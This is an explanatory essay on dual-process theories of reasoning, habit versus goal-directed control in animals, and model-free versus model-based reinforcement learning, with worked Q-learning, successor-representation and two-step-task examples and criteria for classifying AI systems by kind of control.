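# Applying dual-process and multi-system theories of control to AI architectures

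## What psychologists mean by reflexive, model-based and deliberative control

Dual-process and multi-system theories of control, from psychology and neuroscience, hold that the same person or animal can select actions in more than one way. They may respond directly to the situation, predict what each action would bring about, or work through the alternatives step by step. Researchers in artificial intelligence have borrowed much of this vocabulary. They call a policy (the rule, often a neural network, that turns what an agent observes into an action) reflexive or intuitive, call a program that searches through possible futures a planner, and name parts of robots and language models "System 1" and "System 2". It is an open question how much of the psychology also applies to these systems. The question is hard because psychology has several such distinctions. One came from research on human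 reasoning that used logic puzzles, another from research on animal learning in which rats pressed levers, and a third from the mathematics of learning from reward.

Control is *reflexive* when the present situation leads directly to an action, with no prediction of what the action will bring. The term covers innate reflexes, such as jumping back from the kerb when a horn sounds, as well as learned routines. For example, a woman leaving her office most evenings turns left and walks to the station without thinking about it. If she still turns left a week after moving to another part of town, towards a train that no longer takes her home, her routine is a *habit* in the strict sense, a learned response that continues even when she no longer wants its outcome.

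On another evening she sees black clouds, pictures the long walk after the train ride, and takes the bus instead. This is *goal-directed action*. She chooses the bus because of the outcome she expects and how much she values it that night, though she may not put any of this into words. On a third evening a notice tells her that the train line is closed, and she sits down on a bench to think. The bus is full at this hour, and a taxi is too expensive. The tram requires a change, but she could make the connection, so she decides to take it. Then she remembers that the connection does not run on Fridays and goes back to the taxi. This is *deliberative control*, a sequence of intermediate steps in which she considers alternatives, can revise them, and lets them affect the final choice. If she had settled on the taxi at the start and considered the other options only to justify the expense, she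 would still have gone through the steps, but they would not have controlled her choice.

### From two systems to two types of processing

The modern dual-process theory of reasoning goes back to a card puzzle. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a digit on the other, show A, D, 3 and 7. The rule is that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other. Which cards must one turn over to find out whether the rule is true? The answer is A and 7, since only an A paired with another digit can break the rule. About 10% of people choose that pair, according to Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*. Most choose A alone, or A and 3, the cards the rule mentions.

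The psychologists Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans studied this puzzle in the 1970s. They noticed that people who had simply chosen cards matching the words of the rule justified their choice by appealing to the logic of the task. Evans and Stanovich know of no participant who has given matching as the reason. One process seemed to produce the answer and another the explanation, and in 1975 Wason and Evans proposed that reasoning involves both.

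In 1999 Keith Stanovich grouped a dozen or so similar proposals under the deliberately neutral labels "System 1" and "System 2", and by 2004 his list had grown to 23. Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) introduced the labels to general readers at about the time Stanovich and Evans were giving them up.

They objected to the term "System" for two reasons. It suggests two minds or brain structures, one for each kind of thought, which is more than most theorists want to claim. The singular is also misleading, because people use "System 1" for many different things, including emotional regulation, innate modules, implicit learning, and associations that practice has made automatic. Stanovich began calling it the autonomous set of systems. Both authors returned to the older terms *Type 1* and *Type 2 processing*, which distinguish two qualitatively different kinds of processing without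 specifying how many mechanisms carry them out. Social Science Space's *Paper to Advance Debate on Dual-Process Theories Genuinely Advanced Debate* (2024) reports that their 2013 article became the second most cited article published in Sage journals that year, so the revised definitions have been widely visible for over a decade.

Type 1 processing is autonomous, meaning it runs whenever its trigger appears, without controlled attention. It therefore makes little demand on working memory, the limited store in which people hold and manipulate information. Type 2 processing requires working memory. It also involves what Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling, which means keeping the representation of an imagined situation separate from that of the real one. People need this separation to suppose that something is true without starting to believe it.

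The other features usually listed for the two types of processing are correlates, which often accompany one type but don't define it. Evans and Stanovich's examples include speed, capacity, consciousness, abstractness and correctness.

Type 2 processing tends to be slow because working memory handles little at a time, but a person can apply an explicit rule quickly and casually, so a fast answer doesn't prove that Type 1 processing produced it. Effort also varies within Type 2 processing. How hard someone thinks is a matter of style and disposition and varies along a continuum, whereas the division between the two types is not continuous.

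Accuracy is the worst guide to which type of processing produced an answer. Type 1 processing gives good answers in what Evans and Stanovich call benign environments, where practice has tuned it to useful cues. It does badly where such cues are missing, or where someone has arranged them for profit, as supermarket designers do when they lay out a store. Type 2 processing can also go wrong, as when people use it to search selectively for cases that support a conclusion they like.

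Little separates the two types by definition, but some evidence for distinguishing them comes from syllogisms that set logic against belief. In experiments by Evans and colleagues in 1983, participants judged whether conclusions followed from premises. They accepted 89% of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 56% of valid arguments with unbelievable ones. For invalid arguments, the figures were 71% and 10%. Evans and Stanovich concede to their critics that these figures alone show only that belief and logic both influence answers. Stronger evidence came from later experiments in which people answered under time pressure or while holding other material in memory. Their logical accuracy fell, and belief influenced their answers more. If these conditions had merely made the task harder, people should have guessed more, and both influences should have weakened.

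Evans and Stanovich also hold a "default-interventionist" view of how the types interact, in which Type 1 processing supplies a quick default answer and Type 2 processing may or may not replace it. In rival "parallel-competitive" theories, both types work on the problem from the start and settle any conflict at the end. Evans and Stanovich object that the quick process would then always have to wait for the slow one, and that working memory is too limited to use for every decision.

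### Habit, goals and the two formulas

The second distinction comes from a separate tradition of laboratory research on rats. Early in the twentieth century, Edward Thorndike argued that reward strengthens a link between a situation and a response. Edward Tolman argued that the animal learns what its action leads to. Drummond and Niv (2020) explain that the two accounts lead to opposite predictions. If Tolman is right, a rat trained to press a lever for food should press less once it no longer wants the food, or once pressing no longer produces it. On Thorndike's account, neither change should affect how much the rat presses until new experience has weakened the link.

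Anthony Dickinson and others tested this with outcome devaluation, in which the experimenter makes the food worthless after training and watches whether the rats stop pressing the lever. Rats pressed less after moderate training but kept pressing after extensive training on one lever for one food, so both theorists were right about some of the rats. Dickinson concluded that an action starts out goal-directed and becomes habitual with practice. *Hierarchical Action Control* (Balleine and Dezfouli, 2019) sets out the two-part definition researchers now use: an action is goal-directed if it responds both to changes in its causal relation to the outcome and to changes in the outcome's value.

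The third distinction comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning to act from reward. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) proposed that the rat's habits correspond to *model-free* algorithms, which store a score for each action, and its goal-directed actions to *model-based* algorithms, which predict where actions lead.

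A standard model-free rule, known as Q-learning, looks like this:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Q(s,a) is the stored value of taking action a in situation s, an estimate of all the reward that will follow. After acting, the learner receives an immediate reward r and enters a new situation s′. It takes the highest stored value available there, max Q(s′,a′), and multiplies it by a discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) because later reward counts for less. Adding r gives a new estimate of the action's value. The bracketed term is the *prediction error*, the difference between the new estimate and the old one, and the learning rate α sets how far the stored value moves toward the new estimate. To choose an action, the learner needs only to compare stored values.

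The model-based calculation is different:

Q(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γ max Q(s′,a′)]

P(s′|s,a) is the predicted probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′, and R(s,a,s′) is the reward expected from that transition, at its *present* worth. Σ sums over all the situations that might follow. The values on the right-hand side come from the same calculation one step later, so the chooser works forward through a branching tree of possible futures and then takes the action with the highest total.

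An example from Daw and colleagues shows the difference. A rat must press a lever and then go to a food tray. For illustration, α is 0.5, γ is 1, a pellet counts as a reward of 1, and every stored value starts at 0. On the first trial, the value of going to the tray rises to 0.5, but the value of pressing stays at 0 because the press earns no direct reward and leads to a situation that has no value yet. Value spreads back from the food one step per trial, so the value of pressing first rises on the second trial, to 0.25. After the third trial, pressing has a value of 0.5 and going to the tray has a value of 0.875.

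If the rat now learns, away from the lever, that the pellets are worthless, the model-free rule can't use this information. The next press raises the value of pressing to about 0.69, because the tray still has its old value. Pressing loses value only after the rat has visited the tray and found nothing worth having. That visit lowers the tray's value to about 0.44, and another press then lowers the value of pressing to about 0.56. A model-based rat would trace the path from lever to tray to pellet, value the pellet at 0, and have no reason to press even once.

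Daw and colleagues point out that searching a tree takes time and memory, and errors build up with depth, whereas stored values are quick to read but slow to learn and correct. A brain therefore has reason to keep both controllers, and they propose that it relies on whichever gives the less uncertain estimate of the value of the action at hand. This fits several oddities in the rat data. For instance, extensive training does not produce habits when the rat has two actions that earn different foods, presumably because its experience is then spread thinner. The proposal also fits lesion results. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, leaves even heavily trained rats sensitive to the worth of the food, while damage to the prelimbic area of the prefrontal cortex makes even lightly trained rats insensitive to it.

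"Model-based" is ambiguous in a way that will matter for artificial agents. A learner can use a model during training to work out good values or a good policy, and then act by simple look-up. It can also use the model at the moment of choice, which is *decision-time planning*. Daw and colleagues mean decision-time planning, with predictions constructed "on the fly". A system that had run the second formula beforehand and stored the results would press the lever for worthless pellets, just as one using the first formula does.

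The *Pavlovian* controller fits neither formula. It produces responses, such as approaching food or freezing at a threat, that evolution has attached to certain events. Learning can attach these responses to new cues, as when a dog salivates at a bell, but the animal does not learn them from the rewards they bring. David and Harriet Williams reported in 1969 that pigeons kept pecking at a lit key that signalled food even when each peck cancelled the food. In *Multiple decision making systems*, Daw sets the Pavlovian controller beside the habitual and goal-directed ones and assigns each to its own part of the striatum. Pavlovian responses can be mistaken for habitual or goal-directed ones in tests for habit. Balleine and Dezfouli note that Pavlovian responses, like habits, are insensitive to whether they cause the outcome, but unlike habits, they often change when the outcome loses its value.

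### Where the divisions fail to line up

These distinctions do not reduce to a single division between reflexive, habitual, model-free and Type 1 control on one side and goal-directed, model-based, deliberative and Type 2 control on the other.

| Form of control | What selects the action | Does the action change at once when its outcome loses value? |
|---|---|---|
| Pavlovian response | An innate response to an event, or to a cue that predicts it | Often |
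| Habit | A learned link from situation to response | No |
| Choice from model-free values | A stored score for each action | No |
| Goal-directed or model-based choice | A predicted outcome and its present value | Yes |
| Deliberative control | Steps that consider and revise alternatives | Only if the steps take the outcome into account |

Planning can happen without deliberation. On Daw and colleagues' account, a moderately trained rat that stops pressing a lever for food it no longer wants has looked ahead to the outcome, but nobody supposes that it reasoned in words. The search may be only two steps deep. Kool and colleagues (2018) stress that a model-based method takes more time and computation than a look-up, so planning is slower than habit, but it need not be slow. The lever experiments cannot show whether the rat is conscious of any of this. Evans and Stanovich hold that both types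 of processing in people have conscious and nonconscious aspects, so awareness does not distinguish planning from other kinds of control, at least in people.

The rat is an awkward case for Evans and Stanovich. They place choice by simulated consequences under Type 2 processing and regard that capacity as distinctively human, allowing other mammals only rudimentary forms of higher control. The rat's two-step search could be called a rudimentary case. Some human evidence does link model-based choice to Type 2 processing. In the two-step task, a choice experiment built to tell model-based from model-free choosers, people shift towards model-free choice when they are under a simultaneous mental load. Model-based choice in that task therefore seems to draw on working memory. But this evidence comes only from people doing one task. The second formula has no term for working memory, and an artificial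 planner can run it without any component that resembles working memory.

People can also deliberate with a bad model or none. The woman on the bench may reason flawlessly from last year's timetable. Solving the card puzzle requires Type 2 processing, but only to find the combination that would break a rule, not to predict what the world will do next. Someone may also deliberate at length over which option has usually worked out best, which is a slow way of consulting stored values.

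The term "model-based" can also mislead because *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, uses it differently from psychologists. Psychologists use it to describe how an agent chooses actions, whereas the textbook's "model-based reflex agent" uses its model to keep track of things it cannot currently see. A simple reflex agent applies condition–action rules to what it senses right now. The model-based reflex agent applies them to an internal estimate of its situation, which it updates with a model of how the world changes and what its own actions do. It does not compare the futures that different actions would lead to. In the textbook, that begins with the next type, the goal-based agent.

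Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, describe an agent at the centre of a T-maze with food at the end of one upper arm. A hidden context determines which arm has the food, and a coloured cue at the foot of the maze reveals that context. An agent that doesn't represent the context goes straight to an arm and misses the food half the time. One that represents its own uncertainty visits the cue first. The simulated agent in their example plans this path by comparing sequences of moves. But a model-based reflex agent could produce the same path from rules: if the context is unknown, go to the cue; if the context is "left", go left. It would remember what the cue showed and look just as thoughtful. If the food in the left arm then became worthless, it would still go left.

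### Are the categories real?

Psychologists disagree about how much of this is right. The broadest criticism is of the idea that the features of each type occur together. David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued in 2018 that consciousness, efficiency, intentionality and controllability have never been shown to correlate with one another, and that there are good reasons to think they don't. Their examples combine features usually assigned to different types. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents (it costs 5). As the essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* relates the argument, that first thought is uncontrollable, since no experiment has got people to produce a different one, but it is also intentional, because it comes only to someone who is trying to solve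 the problem.

In *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* (2018), Pennycook and colleagues, including De Neys, Evans and Stanovich, replied that the critique targeted an outdated view. They argued that a dual-process theory needs only one dichotomous feature, and that the other features need not correlate with it. In *The Insidious Number Two* (2018), Melnikoff and Bargh responded that a theory has to make predictions, and that a defining feature that correlates with nothing yields none. They also quoted recent passages in which their opponents described Type 1 processing as at once fast, unconscious and efficient.

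The second point is fair, and it should worry anyone who applies the labels in another field, since even people who disown the bundle keep using it. The first point is too hasty, because "requires working memory" does yield predictions. A memory load should impair one kind of response and spare or strengthen the other, and the syllogism experiments found this. The requirement also predicts when a correlation should vanish. People of higher cognitive ability do better on the card puzzle in its abstract form, but Evans and Stanovich report that this advantage largely disappears when realistic content supplies an easy route to the answer. The exchange does show that we can't infer one correlate from another, such as careful from slow or autonomous from fast.

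A related objection is that a single process could produce both intuitive and deliberate judgments. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer argued that both kinds of judgment follow rules and so need no separate mechanisms. Evans and Stanovich answered that any computation can be described by rules, so following rules does not show how many mechanisms there are. The commentary *Only One?* (2013) argued that a theory in which a default answer comes first and reflection sometimes corrects it looks much like the single-process view that the theory's defenders reject. This objection is serious for theories of human reasoning but less so for artificial systems, because an engineer can often inspect and count their components.

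In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (2022), Wim De Neys, a dual-process theorist who had earlier co-written the reply to Melnikoff and Bargh, challenges two assumptions of dual-process theories. The first is *exclusivity*, the belief that some responses can come only from deliberation. One way to test it is to make people answer at once, usually under time pressure or mental load, and then let them take their time to reconsider. In such experiments by Bago and De Neys, people who ended with the correct answer had often given it the first time. The second assumption concerns the *switch*, the mechanism that determines when people stop relying on intuition and start deliberating. In many theories, a conflict between answers triggers the switch. But if only deliberation can produce the logical answer, the intuitive answer has nothing to conflict with until deliberation has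 already begun.

*A view from mindreading on fast-and-slow thinking*, by Low, Butterfill and Michael, argues that research on how people track the beliefs of others offers abundant evidence for exclusivity, so De Neys's conclusion may not carry over from logic puzzles to every domain. Other commentators thought that he had stated the assumption too strongly, and that one can still ask which responses intuition is *likely* to select. Even under this weaker version, a correct answer to a hard problem is not by itself evidence that anyone deliberated.

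The equation of habit with model-free learning has drawn the most damaging criticism. A model-free learner acts on expected reward, even if its figures are stale. Yet William James and Thorndike described habits as responses that a situation sets off directly, with no estimate of reward at all. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, built a model on that older idea. Its habits grow by repetition. In simplified form, each time the agent takes action a in situation s, the strength of the link moves towards its maximum:

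H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + β[1 − H(s,a)]

The links to the actions not taken weaken correspondingly, and β is a learning rate like α. These updates do not use reward. A separate goal-directed controller learns which actions are rewarded, and the habit controller picks up those actions because the goal-directed controller keeps choosing them. In one simulation, action A is rewarded half the time and B never is, until the odds reverse after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed controller soon switches to B, but the habit controller continues to favour A until the agent has chosen B often enough to overwrite the habit. The model reproduces the main signs of habit, including indifference to a devalued outcome, so such indifference does not prove that behaviour was driven by stored values.

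Miller and colleagues point out that model-based and model-free calculations tend to recruit overlapping brain circuits, mostly those involved in goal-directed behaviour. They suggest a different division, in which both kinds of calculation belong to a single value-based system and habit is separate.

Newer experiments support the existence of such value-free learning. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go left or right depending on the pitch of a sound. In the tail of the striatum they found a dopamine signal that followed movement and shrank as the action became predictable from the sound. The signal grew again when the researchers replaced the familiar sound with white noise, and it did not respond to unexpectedly large or small rewards. When they stimulated dopamine there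 during movement, the mice became more likely to repeat the same choice when they heard the same sound. In people, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, found that habits strengthened with repetition and had little to do with value-based measures of habit.

Reward still matters. Greenstreet and colleagues also showed that an animal cannot learn which actions are rewarded from the repetition signal alone; the signal stabilises choices the animal has already learned through reward. The two accounts of habit agree on the behaviour that matters most in practice, since *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* notes that under both of them people act on their past and not on their current goals. They differ on whether past experience leaves a tendency to repeat frequent actions or a stored estimate of each action's reward. That difference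 is substantive for an artificial agent, because a network trained to copy the most frequent move in a set of recorded games has something close to a habit in Miller's sense, while one that stores expected winnings does not.

Balleine and Dezfouli doubt the assumption, shared by both camps, that habit and goal-directed control compete. They first question the evidence for habit. Experimenters usually infer a habit when an animal fails the tests for goal-directed action, but a goal-directed animal may also fail them because it is confused or forgetful, or because it cannot connect what it knows about an outcome with what it wants.

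Balleine and Dezfouli base their positive case on an experiment in which rats learned to alternate between two actions, the first earning one food and the second earning another. After both actions had died out for lack of reward, the experimenters delivered one of the foods for free. The first food revived the second action, which used to come next. If the rats had been treating the food as a goal, it should have revived the first action, which used to earn it. The food was acting as a cue, and it continued to do so after the experimenters devalued it. But when they devalued the food that the revived action had earned, the rats performed that action with less vigour. Balleine and Dezfouli conclude that a stimulus–response link selects a candidate action and an evaluation of its outcome then determines whether the rat performs it, which would make habit and goal-directed control two stages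 of a single choice.

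## Five criteria for assigning a system to a kind of control

Balleine and Dezfouli propose a two-stage account on which the question "Is this lever press a habit?" has no single answer. The same difficulty arises more often with artificial systems, because engineers assemble them from parts and run the parts in loops. Assigning a system to a kind of control therefore requires first specifying which parts belong to the system and the period over which it makes the choice.

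In some chess programs, a neural network suggests moves and a search procedure tries them out. The network alone turns a position into a move in one *forward pass*, a single run from input to output, while the full program compares possible futures. "It plays by reflex" therefore describes the network but not the program as a whole.

The timescale matters just as much. A language model runs a forward pass for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, so a thousand-token answer takes a thousand passes, each of which takes in the text already written. The model could therefore weigh alternatives over the course of an answer without doing so for any single token. On a longer timescale, an agent may revise its stored values overnight and act the next day by looking them up.

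### Why resemblance is not enough

A common shortcut is to compare a system with a list of System 1 and System 2 properties and assign it to the type it most resembles. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a survey of fast decision-making software, gives a typical list. It describes System 1 as fast, effortless, unconscious, parallel, old in evolutionary terms, associative and prone to bias. It describes System 2 as slow, effortful, conscious, sequential, recent and rule-based, and as producing judgments and plans.

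Such lists can give conflicting classifications of a single system. A car's navigation system finds a route in a moment, with no effort or awareness, which suggests System 1, but it also follows explicit rules and delivers a plan, which suggests System 2. The row on evolution doesn't apply to it. Counting the rows that favour each system would not help, since a slower processor would move the navigation system towards System 2 without changing how it finds the route. It is a planner regardless of its speed because it predicts where each road leads and compares the totals for the possible routes.

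Roitman knows the objections to these lists and uses the two labels only as an analogy. He defines a "System 1 decision model" more strictly, as one that produces a bounded output, such as a label or a score, directly and in one or a few passes. He treats speed, cost and calibration (whether events given a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time) as properties to measure afterwards, so a slow or badly calibrated model can still qualify. He is right to separate defining features from correlates, as Evans and Stanovich did for people.

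However, the definition describes the format of the output, not how the system chose it. Roitman calls language models "System 2 machines" because they generate text token by token. But a language model that answers "yes" when asked whether an email is spam may have used a single forward pass to pick that word, just as a spam classifier uses one to pick its label.

Five kinds of evidence bear more directly on how a system chooses.

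| Criterion | What it can establish | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | What the system had the chance to learn, and from what information | Model-free training can produce a planner, and training with a model can produce look-up |
| Explicit parts, such as a world model and a search procedure | That the system is able to predict and compare outcomes | The parts may be idle at the moment of choice, or a network may have learned an equivalent |
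| Behaviour when outcomes or contingencies change without retraining | Which facts about the world the choice depends on | Stored predictions or useful cues can yield a planner's answers |
| Internal plans that researchers can read out and alter | That a representation of future steps affects the action | Readable information may have no effect, and a stored routine can look like a plan |
| Extra sequential computation that improves the choice and on which the choice depends | That the system worked the choice out in steps | More computation can help without any comparison of alternatives |

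### Training method and explicit parts

The training method is usually the easiest evidence to get, because developers publish it. It may be enough to classify a simple agent. An agent that stores only one learned score per action, for example, cannot store a prediction of what the action leads to. But a large network can learn much more than its training rule specifies. Researchers have found internal plans in a network that learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban by model-free training.

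The inference also fails in the other direction. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) describes Dyna, a design by Richard Sutton. A Dyna agent stores values and corrects them using prediction errors, as a model-free learner does. Between real actions, it also corrects them using transitions that it imagines with a learned world model or replays from memory. With enough of this practice, its values come close to those that a full model-based calculation would give, although the agent chooses an action just by looking up its stored values.

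An agent can therefore have explicit parts that play no role in its choices. An engineer can check for this by switching those parts off. If the chess program plays the same moves without its search, the search was not determining them. The comparison needs positions where the network's first suggestion is poor, because in easy positions a working search would just confirm that suggestion.

### Changing what the outcome is worth

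Outcome devaluation tests the choice itself. Suppose rats learn to press a left lever for sugar pellets and a right lever for grain pellets. Each press delivers food with probability 0.8, and both foods are worth 1 to the rats, so after long training the stored value of each lever is 0.8. The experimenters then feed the rats grain in another cage and make them ill, so grain is now worth 0 to them.

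In the lever example, a model-free chooser compares 0.8 with 0.8 and has no preference. A model-based chooser multiplies the probability of each food by its current value. It gets 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the left lever and 0.8 × 0 = 0 for the right, so it presses left.

Two safeguards make the result interpretable. Experimenters compare presses on the two levers because, as *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) points out, a rat that has been ill may press less overall. They also withhold both foods during the test, so equal pressing lowers both stored values equally and leaves them tied. If the right lever still delivered grain, one press would cut its stored value from 0.8 to 0.4 at a learning rate of 0.5, and the model-free chooser would soon avoid it too. Balleine and Dezfouli report that even heavily trained rats quickly stop pressing when the lever delivers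 the devalued food.

Experimenters can also change the contingency, the link between action and outcome, without changing the food's value. They might deliver grain just as often when the rat does not press, so that pressing gains it nothing, or block the usual path through a maze. Stored values do not reflect these changes either.

To run such a test on an artificial agent, researchers freeze its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and then change the value of an outcome or the result of an action. A rat finds out about the grain by eating it, but a frozen network can detect a change only through its inputs. If those inputs contain no information about the change, the agent will fail the test whatever kind of control it uses. Passing is also uninformative if training included many such changes, since the network may have learned a rule for each one, such as "when grain is bad, press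 left".

### The two-step task

Devaluation gives researchers one informative observation per animal. The *two-step task*, which Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011, in effect revalues an outcome on every trial, so researchers can collect hundreds of such observations from one person. In the original version, the person's first choice leads to one of two states, usually the one associated with that choice. The person then chooses again and may win money, with a probability for each option that drifts between 0.25 and 0.75.

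A version with no second choice is enough to show the logic. Option A leads to state X with probability 0.7 and to state Y with probability 0.3, and option B has the reverse probabilities. All values start at 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.5. On the first trial, the chooser takes A, reaches the less likely state, Y, and receives a reward of 1.

A model-free chooser credits the reward directly to the option it took:

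A = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75

B is still at 0.5, so the model-free chooser repeats A. (A learner that followed the one-step Q-learning rule would move A towards the old value of Y, which is also 0.5, and would learn nothing about A on this trial. The standard model-free chooser in this literature therefore uses direct credit.)

The model-based chooser raises the value of Y to 0.75 by the same arithmetic, and leaves X at 0.5. It then works out where each option is likely to lead:

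A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

It switches to B because B is the better way to get back to Y. The table gives both choosers' values for each possible first trial on which they took A.

| What followed A | Model-free values | Model-free choice | Model-based values | Model-based choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (likely), reward | A 0.75, B 0.5 | A | A 0.675, B 0.575 | A |
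| X (likely), no reward | A 0.25, B 0.5 | B | A 0.325, B 0.425 | B |
| Y (unlikely), reward | A 0.75, B 0.5 | A | A 0.575, B 0.675 | B |
| Y (unlikely), no reward | A 0.25, B 0.5 | B | A 0.425, B 0.325 | A |

The two choosers differ only after an unlikely transition. The model-free chooser repeats whatever option came before a reward. For the model-based chooser, the effect of a reward depends on whether the transition was likely, so researchers look for this interaction between reward and transition. People usually show some of both patterns, which researchers have generally attributed to a mix of the two kinds of control.

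### Stored predictions of future states

Some choosers fall between the two formulas. The *successor representation* is a stored table of the states that an agent expects to visit later. The value of a state is then

V(s) = Σ M(s,s′) R(s′)

M(s,s′) is the expected number of future visits the agent will make to state s′ after starting from s, with later visits counting for less. R(s′) is the current reward in s′, and Σ sums over all states. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who usually drives home from work but sometimes takes the subway to a bar. The table entry for the office records how often to expect car, home, subway and bar to follow, but not which leads to which.

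At a fork in a maze, the left path runs through a red hall to a room with food worth 1, and the right path runs through a blue hall to an empty room. Without discounting, the agent's entry for the left path contains one visit to the red hall and one to the food room, so the left path is worth 1 and the right path is worth 0. Someone then puts the agent directly into the room that was empty, where it now finds food worth 2. This changes only R. Back at the fork, the agent multiplies one expected visit by 2 and goes right, without tracing the route step by step.

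Suppose instead that the food stays where it was but the halls swap destinations, so that the red hall now leads to the empty room and the blue hall to the food. The agent is placed in each hall in turn, discovers the change, and corrects its entries for the halls. But it has not set out from the fork since the change, so its entry for the left path still predicts a visit to the food room, and it goes left and finds nothing. A model-based agent would chain the individual links together and go right.

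Outcome devaluation changes only rewards, so an agent with a successor representation passes it. The two-step task can't distinguish this agent from a planner either. For option A, the agent has stored an expected 0.7 visits to X and 0.3 to Y. If X is worth 0.5 and Y is worth 0.75, it values A at 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575, the same as a planner would. Only tests that change transitions, or that put a reward somewhere the agent has rarely gone, can distinguish the two. The agent expects almost no visits to a place it has rarely gone, so even a large reward there adds almost nothing to its estimate.

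Experiments with people use the same design as the maze. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes one in which participants see two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. Later they see only the second and third pictures, with either the rewards or the third pictures swapped between the sequences. They then say which first picture they would rather start from. Both swaps reverse the correct answer, but an unrevised successor representation gives the correct answer only after the reward swap.

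Musial and colleagues built a longer version of this test and gave it to 520 people. The 130 light drinkers who played it in a virtual apartment performed far better after reward changes than after transition changes. After transition changes, they switched paths no more often than in a control condition where they had no reason to switch. This pattern rules out both a standard planner and a standard model-free learner.

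People also adapted well when a new reward appeared in a place they had seldom visited, which did not fit the plain successor representation. Musial and colleagues suggest that participants had stored predictions based on wandering at random, which would give every place some weight. They could not rule out a planner that learns about rewards faster than about transitions. Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025), in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, also argue from reaction times that people use such representations, and examine the unsettled question of how people learn them.

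An agent can also pass a transition test without planning at decision time. Russek and colleagues show that an agent can update its successor representation by replaying old experience between choices, as Dyna updates its values. After enough replay, it will take the right path by look-up. To show that an agent planned at the moment of choice, an experimenter must rule out such updating between the agent's learning of the change and the test, which is fairly easy in a program but hard in a rat.

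### Habits that look like plans

A system that follows learned rules can also look as if it is planning on the two-step task. Akam and colleagues simulated a simpler version in which each first choice leads to its usual second state with probability 0.8, and each second state offers a single option. One second state gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with 0.2, and these reward probabilities swap from time to time.

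In this version, even the plain model-free chooser seemed to show the planner's interaction between reward and transition, because of a preference it had before the trial began. When it strongly prefers an option, that option is usually the correct one, and correct choices mostly lead to reward after the likely transition and no reward after the unlikely one. The chooser then repeats the option because of its old preference, but the analysis attributes the repetition to the latest reward and transition. Adding a term for whether the choice was correct removed the false signal. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, likewise found that small changes to the task can make purely model-free choosers show the pattern supposed to indicate planning.

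Agents that use the last reward as a cue are harder to classify. One simulated agent learned, by model-free means, a separate value for each option after each of four events. The resulting rules were to choose A after a reward at X or nothing at Y, and to choose B after a reward at Y or nothing at X. These are the model-based choices in the table above, but the agent makes them without predicting where either option leads, and it never needs to revise the rules once it has learned them. Only the last trial affects its choices, which distinguishes it from a planner, whose choices also reflect earlier trials with fading weight.

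Another simulated agent lacked even that weakness. It kept a running estimate of which state was currently good and had a fixed response for each state. It earned about as much as the planner, and its choices looked much like the planner's over many trials. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart only by fitting rival models to the full record of choices.

They do not think this overturns the research on people. Cue-following produces only a weak imitation of planning in the original task, and they see strong evidence that people who know the task's structure do plan. They worry more about heavily trained animals, which have time to discover the shortcut. The same worry applies at least as strongly to artificial agents that practise a task for millions of trials.

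The rewards may not encourage planning in any case. In the original task, the simulated planner won on 55.7% of trials and the model-free chooser on 55.8%, compared with 50% for random choice. Simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also showed no advantage for planning, so an agent trained on that task would gain nothing by learning to plan. In the simplified version, the planner won more often than the model-free chooser (64.9% compared with 59.4%), but imitation also works best in that version.

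One remedy is to reverse the transitions occasionally, so that A then leads mostly to Y. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a two-step task with such reversals. A fixed rule that maps "reward at X" to "choose A" fails after each reversal, while a planner can update its model and keep working.

### Plans that look like habits

The opposite error occurs when someone plans with a mistaken idea of the task. *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2020) argues that much of the model-free choice previously found in people comes from misunderstood instructions. It reports that many participants misunderstood how the task worked, and that fuller instructions left little, if any, simple model-free influence.

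Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, compared estimates of how much people relied on model-based choice, on a scale from 0 to 1. The median was 0.39 in the original 2011 study and 0.27 in a replication with 206 people. It was 0.76 and 0.79 in two versions whose instructions used a story, one about magic carpets and one about spaceships, to give a reason for the unlikely transitions. These two versions had only 45 participants between them.

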